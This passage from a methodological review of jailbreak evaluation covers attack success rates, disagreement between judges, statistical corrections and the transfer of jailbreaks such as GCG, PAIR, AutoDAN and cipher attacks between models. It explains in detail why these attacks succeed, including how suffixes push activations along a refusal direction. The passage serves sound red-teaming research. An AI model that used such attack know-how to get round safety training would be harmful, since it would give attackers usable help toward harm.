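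The size of an effect also depends on how vulnerable the target already is. In *The Great Pretender*, some attacks succeeded 80% to 96% of the time against models that the authors describe as having relatively limited safety training. If a frontier system refuses almost everything, its ASR can't fall much, but a small rise can multiply its risk. In that respect, it may be more like Llama 2 7B under LAA than like the models on which Monteuuis and colleagues based their advice about temperature.

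The evidence on repeated attempts covers a somewhat wider range of models. Feng and colleagues tested GPT-4.1-mini, and Schaeffer and colleagues analysed data from versions of Claude, GPT-4 and Gemini. The estimator for stored responses applies to any model because it only requires counting. Values such as α do not carry over from one model to another, since Feng and colleagues obtained different values for each combination of attack, target and judge.

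Hosted models can give different responses to the same prompt even at temperature 0. Monteuuis and colleagues sent 20 harmless prompts to two Claude models at this setting, ten times each. They used harmless prompts because they expected testing jailbreaks on commercial models to break the providers' terms of service. The responses were identical 98.5% of the time for Haiku 4.5, but only 58.5% for Sonnet 4.6. Many of the differences may have been small changes of wording, and the test doesn't show how often a refusal would turn into an answer.

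## Experiments that vary the judge

Two judges can disagree about whether a response is a success, so the ASR can change even when the model, the attack and the response text stay the same.

### Kinds of judge

The simplest judge is a list of refusal phrases such as "I cannot", and any response that contains none of them counts as a success. *GuidedBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 37 jailbreak papers and found that most relied on word lists. A model can avoid every listed phrase without providing anything useful, for example by rewording the question or repeating one word. It can also use a listed phrase and then answer in full.

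Trained classifiers, such as Llama Guard and the one that comes with HarmBench, learn from examples that people have labelled and return a verdict or a score. They can do badly on text unlike their training examples, and *A Coin Flip for Safety* gives three reasons to expect such text in jailbreak research: attacks distort the responses, each target model has its own style, and some kinds of harm are harder to recognise than others.

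A researcher can instead give a general-purpose language model the request, the response and a written scoring guide. The guide from StrongREJECT, which is also the name of a test set, asks whether the response refuses (r is 1 if so and 0 if not), how specific it is (s, from 1 to 5) and how convincing it is (c, from 1 to 5). The score is

(1 − r) × (s + c − 2)/8.

A refusal scores 0, and an answer with top marks for both qualities scores 1. Two marks of 3 give 0.5, and raising one of them to 4 gives 0.625. Under the guide, a response is a refusal if it contains nothing that would help with the request, even if the model never declined. Disclaimers don't usually lower the score, and in cases of doubt the judge must choose the higher mark.

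A response that only restates the question passes a check against a list of refusal phrases but scores 0 on StrongREJECT. For a request about fraud, the StrongREJECT score better reflects whether an attacker gets usable help, but rating how convincing an answer is does not test whether its instructions work. Usefulness is a less natural test for a request to write a threatening message, because the text itself is the harm.

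Language models can also refuse to judge. In *GuidedBench*, GPT-4o declined to score 2.4% of the responses because of their content, and GPT-4o-mini declined 5.5%. The researchers gave GPT-4o's missing cases the top score and stopped using GPT-4o-mini.

Researchers usually check other judges against human labels, but human labellers also disagree. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), two safety experts labelled 270 responses and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.692, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Labelling instructions also differ. The labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted a response as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its code would not run.

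### Eight attacks and three judges

Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen3 8B, using the same 50 AdvBench requests. They judged the results with a word list, with the classifier from the 2023 Generation Exploitation study, and with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that followed the StrongREJECT guide and counted scores above 0.5 as successes. The table gives the average over the three targets.

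| Attack | Word list | Classifier | Qwen3 with StrongREJECT guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into languages with little training data | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Rewriting by the target model itself | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
| DeepInception (nested fictional scenes) | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| GCG | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| AutoDAN | 63.3% | 6.7% | 36.7% |
| Persuasion techniques | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
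| Example questions and answers placed before the request | 14.0% | 1.3% | 15.3% |
| No attack | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |

Translation ranks first with the word list and the classifier but last with the scoring guide. Persuasion goes from seventh with the word list to first with the guide. The rank correlation between the word-list and guide columns is about −0.46, where 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse. Without translation it is −0.18, so the word list is almost no help in predicting how the guide will rank the other seven attacks.

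The translation result has a fairly clear explanation. Software translated the models' responses back into English before they were judged. Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 selected responses from Vicuna and found that 31 only translated the request. Vicuna had apparently treated the request as a translation task, and a translated request contains no refusal phrase.

A transfer study that used the word list would have greatly overstated how well this attack transfers. All three models received the same translated requests, so Vicuna can serve as the source. The word list counts all 50 requests as successes on Vicuna, 46 on Llama 2 and 48 on Qwen3, which gives conditional transfer rates of 92% and 96%. By the scoring guide, the attack succeeded on three requests on Vicuna, one on Llama 2 and none on Qwen3. The word list consistently mistook a harmless behaviour that the models shared for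 a successful attack.

The classifier is stricter than the guide on some attacks and more lenient on others. It gives DeepInception a success rate of 0%, compared with 37.3% under the guide, and gives translation 62.7%. Part of the difference may come from how each procedure handled attacks with several responses per request. The word list counted a success if any response lacked a refusal phrase, the classifier judged one response picked by a separate model, and the guide used the highest score.

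These results show that the judges disagree, but not which one is right, because Nguyen and colleagues had no human labels for individual responses. The Qwen3 judge was also not independent of the attacks, since the same model wrote the persuasion prompts and guided PAIR's search. Under that judge, persuasion ranked first but PAIR only sixth. Nguyen and colleagues also ran the experiment only once, and they allowed some attacks more responses per request than others, from one for DeepInception to as many as 25 for rewriting.

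### A reversal caused by the budget

Nguyen and colleagues next kept the scoring guide the same and changed the budgets of two attacks on Vicuna. Rewriting succeeded on 64% of the requests with five separate searches, and DeepInception succeeded on 32% with one response. When they gave DeepInception five responses and rewriting a single search of up to five rounds, DeepInception rose to 66% and rewriting fell to 16%.

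The number of attempts could account for most of this. If every request were equally hard, at least one of five independent searches with a 16% success rate would succeed 58% of the time (1 − 0.84^5), close to the original 64%. The same calculation for five DeepInception responses with a 32% success rate gives 85%. The actual 66% is lower, as expected if some requests were much harder than others.

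The new budgets may still have been unequal. In the main experiment, the judge saw only the last revision from each rewriting search. If that was also true here, it judged five responses for DeepInception and one for rewriting. Nguyen and colleagues say they can't separate the effect of the number of responses from that of the number of searches.

They ran no significance tests, but their totals are enough for a rough one. If the two attacks succeeded on entirely different requests, the least favourable case, an exact paired test gives a p-value of about 0.03 for the original difference and below 0.001 for the reversed one. Chance in the responses is therefore unlikely to explain the reversal, at least on these 50 requests.

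The judge matters just as much in their test of 100 responses to each unchanged request. The word list's ASR of 100% means only that every request drew at least one response without a refusal phrase, and some of those responses were incoherent. A judge that wrongly passed 0.7% of failed responses would produce the scoring guide's ASR of 50% even if the model had never given a harmful answer. The informal estimate of 42% suggests that most of these successes were real, but it was a subjective reading without written criteria.

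### How judge errors change a comparison

Let a be the true success rate. The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of true successes that it passes, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it wrongly passes. The judge's successes are then a share TPR of the true successes plus a share FPR of the failures, so

expected ASR = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a).

The expected ASR can also be written as FPR + (TPR − FPR) × a, where a is the attack's true success rate. If a judge's TPR is higher than its FPR and both rates are the same for every attack, its errors shrink the gaps between the attacks' expected ASRs but don't change their order. The order can reverse only if the judge's error rates differ between attacks.

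This helps explain why *The Great Pretender* found stable rankings while Nguyen and colleagues found reversals. *The Great Pretender* changed the number of harmful verdicts required, and the order of PAIR, TAP and Best-of-N stayed the same. All the verdicts came from the same judge, so its tendency to favour one attack's responses over another's probably changed little. Nguyen and colleagues replaced the judge with ones that defined success differently, and tested attacks that produce very different text. If the scoring guide's verdicts on the translation attack were correct, the word list counted about 96% of that attack's failures as successes, a far larger share than it can have done for most other attacks.

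In an experiment with ten attacks, Huang and colleagues found that judges based on language models ranked the attacks in broadly the same order, while a refusal-word list almost reversed the order of the attacks that need no access to a model's internals. The stable order in *The Great Pretender* is therefore not evidence that a ranking would stay the same if a scoring guide replaced a word list.

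The choice of judge can skew a comparison of models even when the ranking of attacks stays the same. In *The Great Pretender*, the larger Llama Guard gave lower rates than the smaller one, and the difference grew with the size of the target model, reaching 20 percentage points for the 70-billion-parameter model. The choice of Llama Guard could therefore affect whether that model looks safer than a small one.

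Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each. The expected ASR is 46% for model A and 60% for model B. These figures imply the following error rates:

| | TPR | FPR | Accuracy | Expected ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.76 | 0.16 | (0.76 + 0.84)/2 = 80% | 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 46% |
| Model B | 0.90 | 0.30 | (0.90 + 0.70)/2 = 80% | 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 60% |

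The judge more often misses true successes on model A and more often raises false alarms on model B. Its accuracy is the same on both, so reporting only accuracy would hide the problem. Testing more requests would not fix it, because the measured rates would still converge on 46% and 60%.

Chouldechova and colleagues also cite a real case from an earlier study. Claude 2.1 had a particular way of responding safely that both a rule-based judge and a GPT-4 judge often mistook for harmful. The judges rarely made this mistake with other models.

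### Judges checked against human labels

Researchers seldom report a judge's errors separately for each target model. One exception, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), compared a panel of three automated evaluators with human labels on 600 responses. The panel matched the human labels on 89.0% of the responses. It counted 2.3% of the failed attempts as jailbreaks and missed 23.6% of the true jailbreaks. Its false positive rate was 4.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and below 3% for every other model. Its miss rate was highest for Gemini 3.1 Pro (24.7%) and Grok 4.3 (23.0%).

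These differences are small, and the sample is too small to measure them well. The published percentages imply about 245 true jailbreaks and 355 failures, so the panel raised about eight false alarms across all the models. Gemini's higher false-alarm rate may come from two or three responses. Even if the measured differences were exact, they would matter little. With a true jailbreak rate of 10%, the expected ASR would be about 11.7% for Gemini and 9.5% for a model with a TPR of 0.77 and an FPR of 0.02. The type of harm made a larger difference. The panel missed 33% of the true jailbreaks in biology and 11.4% in cybersecurity, so a model that is weak mainly in biology would look safer than it is.

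The researchers re-examined only the cases in which the panel and the human label disagreed. This can correct a labeller's mistake, but it can't reveal a response that the panel and the labeller both misjudged.

Other judges make quite different errors. *SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that take audio input, published the full counts for 500 responses. Its judge wrongly flagged 43 of 314 safe responses and missed only 3 of 186 unsafe ones. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* reports a false positive rate of 3.7% and a false negative rate of 9.6%, but these are shares of all 270 responses. Together with the paper's reported precision (the share of flagged responses that were truly unsafe), they imply that the two rates the formula needs are about 13% each.

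| | Agreement with people | True successes missed | Failures wrongly passed | Expected ASR if true rate is 10% | Expected ASR if true rate is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Security Leaderboard* | 89.0% | 23.6% | 2.3% | 10% | 39% |
| *SARSteer* | 90.8% | 1.6% | 13.7% | 22% | 56% |
| *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* | 86.7% | 13.4% | 13.2% | 21% | 50% |

The three judges agree with humans about equally often, but for a model with a true ASR of 50%, they would report ASRs ranging from 39% to 56%. The judges scored different responses, so the table can't be used to rank them. It does show that knowing a judge has "about 90% agreement with humans" is not enough to interpret an ASR.

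Even a low false positive rate matters when successes are rare. With the error rates from *AI Security Leaderboard* and a true ASR of 1%, the measured rate would be about 3%, and three in four of the recorded successes would be false. If the source model had a true rate of 10%, about a fifth of the attack prompts kept for transfer would never have worked. Retries make this worse because, if the errors are independent, a 2.3% chance of a false positive per response becomes 21% over ten responses to a request.

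*MultiBreak* (2026), a set of multi-turn jailbreaks, provides more evidence of differences between targets. It compared two judges with human labels on answers from five models. GPT-4.1-mini's agreement with the labellers was especially low on DeepSeek and Qwen3. Llama Guard agreed with the labellers more often overall but flagged many more harmless answers.

The most pessimistic result comes from *A Coin Flip for Safety*, which collected 6,642 human labels for responses from four open-weight models. On a sample balanced between harmful and harmless responses for each attack and model, four judges did only slightly better than chance on average. However, people labelled only responses that a StrongREJECT classifier had flagged as harmful. This removed nearly all the plain refusals, which are the easiest cases to judge, so the judges would probably do much better on the full output of an experiment.

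The selection does show how unreliable a flag can be after heavy sampling. By the paper's counts, people rated 1,437 of the flagged responses harmful, or 22%. (The text gives 78%, apparently because the harmful and harmless percentages were switched.) Many attack runs made thousands of tries per request, so even a judge with a low false positive rate would have had many chances to flag a harmless response.

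### Recovering the true rate

Solving the formula for a gives

a = (ASR − FPR)/(TPR − FPR).

Epidemiologists have long used this correction, the Rogan-Gladen estimator, to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for language-model judges, with TPR and FPR estimated from human-labelled responses. In the example, the correction gives (0.46 − 0.16)/0.60 = 50% for model A and (0.60 − 0.30)/0.60 = 50% for model B.

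The correction makes the estimate less precise. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives its large-sample distribution for the case where the labelled responses are independent of those in the main test. With n judged responses, m₁ labelled successes and m₀ labelled failures, the standard error is roughly

√(ASR(1 − ASR)/n + a² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁ + (1 − a)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀) / (TPR − FPR).

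Suppose the study judges one response to each of 300 requests per model, and people label 100 successes and 100 failures from each model.

| Estimate for model A | Rate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's rate, uncorrected | 46% | ±5.6 points |
| Corrected, with TPR and FPR known exactly | 50% | ±9.4 points |
| Corrected, with TPR and FPR estimated from 200 labels | 50% | ±13.1 points |

Before correction, model B appears 14 points more vulnerable than model A, with an interval of about 6 to 22 points. A researcher would call that a significant difference, although the models are equally vulnerable. After correction, the difference is zero, plus or minus about 18 points. This result is correct but not very useful, since it is still compatible with a large true difference in either direction.

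A better judge can narrow the margin of error considerably, because the whole expression is divided by TPR − FPR. If that gap fell from 0.6 to 0.2, the same errors under the square root would produce a margin three times as wide. If the gap were zero, no correction would be possible, because the judge would count successful and failed jailbreaks as successes equally often.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that pooling the labels from both models to reduce labelling costs can bias a comparison when the judge's errors differ between models. In the example, the pooled TPR is 0.83 and the pooled FPR is 0.23, which gives corrected rates of 38% for model A and 62% for model B. The false difference between the models is 23 points with this correction, compared with 14 points without correction.

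*A Coin Flip for Safety* uses a simpler correction, multiplying the ASR by the judge's precision. This removes the false alarms but doesn't add back the successes the judge missed, so the result is TPR × a instead of a. The correction gives 38% for model A and 45% for model B. With a judge that misses a quarter of all jailbreaks, it would make every model look safer than it is.

All these corrections assume that the human labels are correct. They also work only for the scoring procedure that people checked. If a request counts as a success when any of ten responses passes, researchers need to use the labelled set to measure how often that whole procedure is wrong.

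### A checklist for each request

A researcher can also try to make the judge's task easier. Huang and colleagues (ICLR 2026) wrote a checklist for each of 200 harmful questions. Each checklist contains an average of 4.3 facts or steps that a useful answer would include. The judge decides only whether each item is present, and the response's score is the share of items found. The reported ASR is the average of these scores.

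GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Doubao 1.5 Pro each scored the same responses. The variance between evaluators was 0.0077 with the checklists, compared with 0.0429 for StrongREJECT, 0.0435 for HarmBench and 0.0450 for PAIR's judge, a reduction of 82% to 83% against complete judging systems. The abstract's figure of "at least 76.03%" comes from a comparison with StrongREJECT's specificity mark alone. "At least" is not quite right, because the reduction was only 72.6% against StrongREJECT's convincingness mark.

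Some of this reduction would happen with any checklist. Averaging 4.3 yes-or-no decisions with independent errors reduces the variance by 1 − 1/4.3, or 77%, even if each decision is as unreliable as a single overall verdict. Errors about the same response are probably related, so averaging probably reduces the variance by less than this. Low scores also leave less room for disagreement, and a judge that gave every response zero would have no variance.

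The human check is better evidence that the checklists are accurate. Two experts labelled 700 cases and agreed on 93.4%. DeepSeek-V3, which produced the published scores, agreed with one expert on 97.1% and with the other on 94.9%. However, the experts could agree on the labels even if a checklist contained the wrong criteria.

The best attack scored only about 30%, although success rates above 90% had been reported elsewhere for some of the attacks. These rates measure different things, because an answer with half the checklist items counts as half a success here but might count as a full success under another judge. Many answers also lacked details that the question hadn't asked for. When the researchers added the checklist items to the questions, AutoDAN's score rose from 30.1% to 83.8%, while its StrongREJECT score rose only from 73.1% to 85.3%. The low original score is therefore weak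 evidence that the models were withholding that information.

### Scores and the ability of the target

A judge that rewards specific, convincing answers may give a capable model a higher ASR only because it writes better answers. Suppose two models stop refusing on 60% of requests under the same attack. The weaker model gives a useful answer in 65% of those cases and the stronger one in 90%. The ASR is then 39% for the weaker model and 54% for the stronger one, while a judge that only detected refusals, and did so perfectly, would give both models 60%.

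*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides indirect evidence for this effect. The Anthropic researchers gave five Claude models multiple-choice science questions, with and without each of 28 jailbreaks. Under jailbreaks, Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its normal accuracy (20.4 percentage points), while Opus 4.6 at its maximum thinking setting lost 7.7% (7.1 points).

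Nineteen of the jailbreaks hide the question in a cipher, and the weaker models often failed to decode it. With other kinds of jailbreak, such as role-play, the loss was below 10% for Sonnet 4 and more capable models. Differences in ability should therefore matter most for encoded attacks, or when one of the models is small. The loss across all models also varied by task, at 21.8% on the benchmark that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on one that mostly tests recall.

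Zhu and colleagues measured accuracy on questions with one correct option, not ASR. A StrongREJECT judge rates free text and can't easily check whether it is true, so a fluent model might earn a high score for a wrong answer. That would make the effect of ability on ASR larger than the accuracy figures suggest. All five models also came from one developer. The study makes it plausible that stronger models get higher scores for the same degree of compliance, but it doesn't establish the size of the effect.

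In a transfer experiment, the source is often a small open-weight model and the target a much more capable one. An attack prompt that confuses the source may get a clear answer from the target, so it can score higher on the target even if both models refuse equally often. The higher score is correct if the estimand is the chance that an attacker gets useful help, but it doesn't show that the target's safety training is weaker. To support that claim, a study would also have to report how often each model declined. StrongREJECT's refusal mark can't measure this because it counts unhelpful answers as refusals.

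## Transfer experiments on open-weight models

Experiments on open-weight models can examine why a jailbreak transfers as well as how often, because researchers can record what happens inside the models. Angell and colleagues used their 20 models to test whether transfer is more predictable between models that represent text in similar ways.

### Similar models and shared jailbreaks

The models were seven versions of Llama 3, seven of Gemma and six of Qwen2.5, with between 0.5 billion and 70 billion parameters. At a temperature of 0.6, each model gave ten responses to each of the 10,329 attack prompts (33 strategies applied to 313 requests). GPT-4o-mini scored the roughly two million responses from 0 to 1 using the StrongREJECT rubric.

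Strength is the mean of a prompt's ten scores, while success depends only on the highest. A prompt that scores 0.9 once and 0 nine times is therefore weak (0.09) but successful. A single response per prompt would have been an unreliable measure of either, because nearly one prompt in five received both the lowest and the highest possible score among its ten.

To measure how similar two models are, Angell and colleagues gave each model 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded its activations, the numbers a model calculates as it processes text, at the last token of each prompt and about four-fifths of the way through the layers. For each prompt, they found the 100 other prompts with the closest activations, its nearest neighbours. The similarity of two models is the number of neighbour links that appear in both, divided by the number that appear in at least one. If two models share 60 of every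 100 neighbours, their similarity is 60/140, or 0.43. Neighbours picked at random would give about 0.005. The measure works for models of different sizes because it compares lists of neighbours rather than activations. The prompts are harmless so that refusals don't affect the measure.

For each of the 380 ordered pairs of models, they then calculated the AUROC, which measures how well strength on the source separates prompts that succeed on the target from those that fail. They averaged the two directions for each pair.

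Every pair with high similarity had a high AUROC, but so did some pairs with low similarity, so high similarity seems to be sufficient but not necessary for predictable transfer. Among models with at least 14 billion parameters, the AUROC rose more steadily with similarity, which Angell and colleagues took as a sign that the link strengthens with scale. In a separate experiment on three pairs of models from different families, increasing the similarity increased transfer, which suggests that the link is at least partly causal.

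### How much 380 pairs can show

Averaging the two directions leaves 190 distinct values from only 20 models. Each model appears in 19 of them, so one unusual model can move 19 points in the plot.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose each pair's AUROC is the sum of a contribution from each of its two models and one specific to the pair, and that all these contributions have the same variance, σ². Someone who treated the 190 values as independent would calculate the variance of their average as 3σ²/190. The correct variance is

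4σ²/20 + σ²/190,

which is 13 times as large, so the true standard error is 3.6 times the naive one. Adding more pairs from the same 20 models would not help, since the first term depends only on the number of models. The correlation between similarity and AUROC has the same problem, because similarity also depends on both models in a pair.

The remedy is to resample whole models, as one does with whole templates when attack prompts share them. The researcher draws 20 models at random from the original 20, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. An average draw contains about 13 different models. The researcher then forms all the pairs among the drawn models, leaves out any pairing of a model with its own copy, and recalculates the correlation. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results gives an approximate confidence interval.

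This method would have very little data for testing the claim about scale. Only six of the models have at least 14 billion parameters, which gives 15 pairs, and six draws with replacement from those models include only about four different ones on average. Three of the six are 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3. The steadier trend among large models could easily come from a few of them.

A permutation test is a better way to check for any link because it keeps the dependence within each grid intact. The researcher shuffles the model names in the similarity grid, leaves the AUROC grid unchanged, and counts how often a shuffled grid gives a correlation at least as high as the real one.

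Neither method deals with confounding. Models from one family tend to share training data, and their developers may have taught them to refuse with the same examples. They could share jailbreaks for that reason and also happen to have similar activations. In the experiment, 57 of the 190 pairs are within a family. Suppose these pairs average 0.45 in similarity and 0.85 in AUROC, while the other pairs average 0.25 and 0.70. Suppose also that the standard deviations are 0.08 for similarity and 0.07 for AUROC in both groups, and that similarity and AUROC are unrelated within each group. The correlation over all 190 pairs would still be about 0.53. Calculating it for only the 133 pairs from different families would remove this effect, and so would a permutation test that shuffles names only within families.

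Model size could have a similar effect. Several of the 33 strategies encode the request, and Zhu and colleagues found that weaker models often fail to decode such text. The same encoded prompts may therefore jailbreak two large models simply because both can decode them. If large models also have similar activations, activation similarity will seem to predict transfer even if it is unrelated to safety training.

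Angell and colleagues also chose the layer that best predicted transfer, then used the same models to show that similarity predicts transfer. This probably makes the relationship look somewhat stronger than it is. They could have used half of the models to choose the layer and the other half to test the relationship.

Even without these problems, a high AUROC would not mean that jailbreaks transfer often, because it measures only ranking. Suppose a researcher sends 1,000 attack prompts to two targets, and 500 succeed on the first and 10 on the second. Both targets can have an AUROC of 0.9. But if the researcher sends only the 100 prompts that were strongest on the source, up to 100 can work on the first target and no more than 10 on the second.

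Mild requests that every model answers raise the AUROC as well as the lift. Comparing only attack prompts made from the same request can reduce this problem, and would show whether the source model can be used to identify the better jailbreak.

The intervention gives some support to the causal claim and makes it unlikely that family membership explains the whole link. The correlation alone supports the weaker conclusion that, in three families of text-only models from 2024 or earlier, pairs of models with very similar activations tended to rank attack prompts similarly.

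### What happens inside the target

Most of the 33 strategies are ready-made wordings that nobody had fitted to the source model. A GCG string, or suffix, is adjusted by a search program to one model's internals, so it is less obvious why it should work on other models. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, studied when it does. For each of four models (Qwen2.5 3B, Llama 3.2 1B, Vicuna 13B and Llama 2 7B), they ran GCG with 100 different random seeds on each of the 100 requests in JailbreakBench, which gave 10,000 suffixes per model.

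Their main experiment tested transfer between requests on a single model. They attached each suffix to the 99 requests that GCG had not developed it for, which gave 990,000 combinations per model. They tested transfer between models only for Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2, with 9,900 combinations in each direction. Llama 3 70B judged the responses, and a human checker agreed with it on 98.65% of a sample of 2,000.

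The predictors come from earlier work on a "refusal direction". Researchers find this direction by subtracting a model's average activation for harmless prompts from its average activation for harmful ones. Ball and colleagues used it to define three quantities:

- refusal connectivity, how far the activation for the plain request lies along the refusal direction;
- suffix push, how far the suffix moves the activation back along that direction;
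- orthogonal shift, how far the suffix moves the activation in all other directions.

They related these to the chance of success, p, with a mixed-effects logistic regression:

log(p/(1 − p)) = overall level + refusal connectivity + suffix push + orthogonal shift + pairwise products of these three + target request + source request + suffix.

The last three terms allow for some requests being easier to jailbreak and some suffixes being stronger, as the request and source terms do in a hierarchical model. This is much better than treating 990,000 results as independent, but it assumes that each predictor has the same effect for every request and suffix. If the effects vary, the published significance levels overstate the evidence.

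The table gives the coefficients for the three main predictors. Each is the change in the log-odds of success when the predictor rises by one standard deviation, so a coefficient of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

| Test | Refusal connectivity | Suffix push | Orthogonal shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within Qwen2.5 3B | −1.29 | 3.05 | 0.29 |
| Within Vicuna 13B | −4.85 | 3.45 | −0.78 |
| Within Llama 2 7B | −1.38 | 3.61 | −0.28 |
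| Within Llama 3.2 1B | −0.18 (not significant) | 1.06 | 0.53 |
| From Llama 3.2 to Qwen2.5 | −1.26 | 1.34 | 0.53 |
| From Qwen2.5 to Llama 3.2 | −1.64 (not significant) | −0.99 (not significant) | 1.59 (not significant) |

Suffix push has a large positive effect within all four models. For an average request and suffix on Qwen2.5, a push one standard deviation above the mean raises the predicted chance of success from 2.9% to 39%. On Llama 3.2, it nearly triples the odds, but the predicted chance rises only from 0.14% to 0.41%.

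Similarity in meaning between two requests had much less effect on whether a suffix carried over from one to the other. The effect was statistically significant for every model, but even tiny effects tend to be significant with 990,000 observations. It multiplied the odds of success by only about 1.06 for Vicuna and explained no more than 5% of the variation for any model.

The other coefficients are harder to interpret. Orthogonal shift has a positive effect for all four models when it is the only predictor, but a negative one for Vicuna and Llama 2 when the others are included. Refusal connectivity and push also overlap by definition, because push is the request's starting position along the refusal direction minus its position with the suffix. Their coefficients therefore can't be read as separate causes.

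The effect of refusal connectivity may also be large in Vicuna simply because, as Ball and colleagues note, the model answers some requests without any suffix. These requests probably have low refusal connectivity and succeed with almost any suffix. A count of 990,000 includes them, because it covers all 100 requests. A no-attack control would identify them, and Ball and colleagues do exclude them from their plots.

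Calculating push requires running the model on the request with the suffix attached. Push therefore describes the model's state just before it answers, which helps explain a success but can't predict it from the source model. Ball and colleagues also tested the explanation directly by rewording requests to change their refusal connectivity. Success moved in the expected direction, but the correlations were small (−0.08 for Qwen2.5 and −0.18 for Llama 3.2).

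The evidence on transfer between models is thin. Transfer from Llama 3.2 to Qwen2.5 shows a pattern similar to transfer within Qwen2.5. From Qwen2.5 to Llama 3.2, too few attempts succeeded for the regression to estimate anything reliably. Its overall level of −23.25 implies that a typical combination has less than a one-in-ten-billion chance of succeeding, an implausible estimate that results from having so few successes.

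### Average transfer rates

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"), surveyed jailbreak research and tested 13 attacks. To test transfer, they developed attack prompts on DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B, and sent them to Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.2 3B. All of these models except Claude are open-weight. The requests came from HarmBench.

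LLM-Adaptive, an attack guided by a model's next-token probabilities, had the highest average transfer rate, at 43.4%. A cipher-based attack had the lowest, at 3.7%. These rates are plain ASRs on the target, not conditional transfer rates.

Xu and colleagues also report a transfer ratio, the ASR on the target divided by the ASR on the source. A ratio above 1 should mean that an attack works better on the target. Three attacks have an average ratio above 1, but averaging ratios can be very misleading when some of the source ASRs are small. The table compares the published averages with the ratio of the average ASRs, using the direct ASRs that the paper reports elsewhere for the four source models.

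| Attack | Average ASR on sources | Average ASR on targets | Published average ratio | Ratio of the averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-Adaptive | 74.3% | 43.4% | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| PAP (persuasion) | 48.1% | 35.8% | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| PAIR | 39.0% | 28.4% | 1.34 | 0.73 |
| Flip | 43.9% | 22.9% | 1.32 | 0.52 |
| DrAttack | 26.1% | 11.4% | 2.62 | 0.44 |

DrAttack has the highest published ratio, although its success rate on the targets was less than half its rate on the sources. The ratio is probably high because DrAttack succeeded on only 2.5% of requests to Claude, one of the four sources. If its prompts had an 11.4% success rate on the targets regardless of source, the ratio would be 4.6 for Claude and between 0.2 and 0.7 for the other three, averaging 1.5 across all four.

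Xu and colleagues suggest the ratios are high because prompts developed on a well-defended model can fail there and still break a weaker one. That may well happen with prompts developed on Claude, but the average ratios don't show that these attacks generally do better on the targets. The denominators are also unstable, since the paper gives the ASR for Flip on Claude with HarmBench requests as 26.5% in one table and 5.0% in another.

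If the researchers sent the same prompts to the source and the target, the conditional transfer rate (the share of source successes that also succeed on the target) can't be higher than the ratio of the averages, given in the last column of the table. For LLM-Adaptive, the rate over all the pairs is therefore at most about 58%. It could be much lower if some of the target successes came from prompts that had failed on the source.

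The results also depend heavily on which models the researchers chose, because they used only four source models and three target models. The gap between 43% for LLM-Adaptive and 36% for PAP might close or reverse with different models.

Cai and colleagues reported transfer rates for every source-target pair under two attacks, GCG and AutoDAN. The sources were three large models (Llama 3 70B, Qwen1.5 72B and Phi-3-medium), and the targets were six very small ones with 125 million to 1 billion parameters. The highest rate was 0.88 for GCG and 0.53 for AutoDAN, and most of the AutoDAN rates were below 0.2. With 50 requests, a rate of 0.88 has a 95% interval of about 0.76 to 0.94, and the highest rate in a grid is usually partly due to chance.

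They conclude that GCG prompts generalise better, while AutoDAN prompts are more closely tailored to their source. This conclusion follows if the grid shows conditional transfer rates. If it shows joint success, as their formula implies, the near-zero rates for AutoDAN prompts from Phi-3 could simply mean that AutoDAN seldom broke Phi-3.

The high GCG rates have a different weakness. They occurred mainly on OPT-125M and SmolLM-135M, and OPT-125M is a text predictor without safety training, so it might answer the harmful requests without any jailbreak. Cai and colleagues compared the attack prompts with harmless prompts, which is a sensible test for a safeguard but doesn't replace a no-attack control. They also found that the transfer rate for GCG stayed about the same throughout the search, although it should have risen if the search were producing the transfer.

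### Jailbreaks that fail to transfer

Angell and colleagues cite two negative results from 2024 as evidence that transfer is inconsistent, especially when the target has had preference training or other heavy safety training. The first is *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, by Meade, Patel and Reddy, where "triggers" are strings like those that GCG finds. The second is *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, by Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues. Vision-language models accept images as well as text.

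Later work has not overturned this. In an experiment by Ball and colleagues, suffixes from Qwen2.5 almost never worked on Llama 3.2. Xu and colleagues tested 13 attacks, 3 of which had average transfer rates below 8%. The positive results are compatible with these failures for several reasons.

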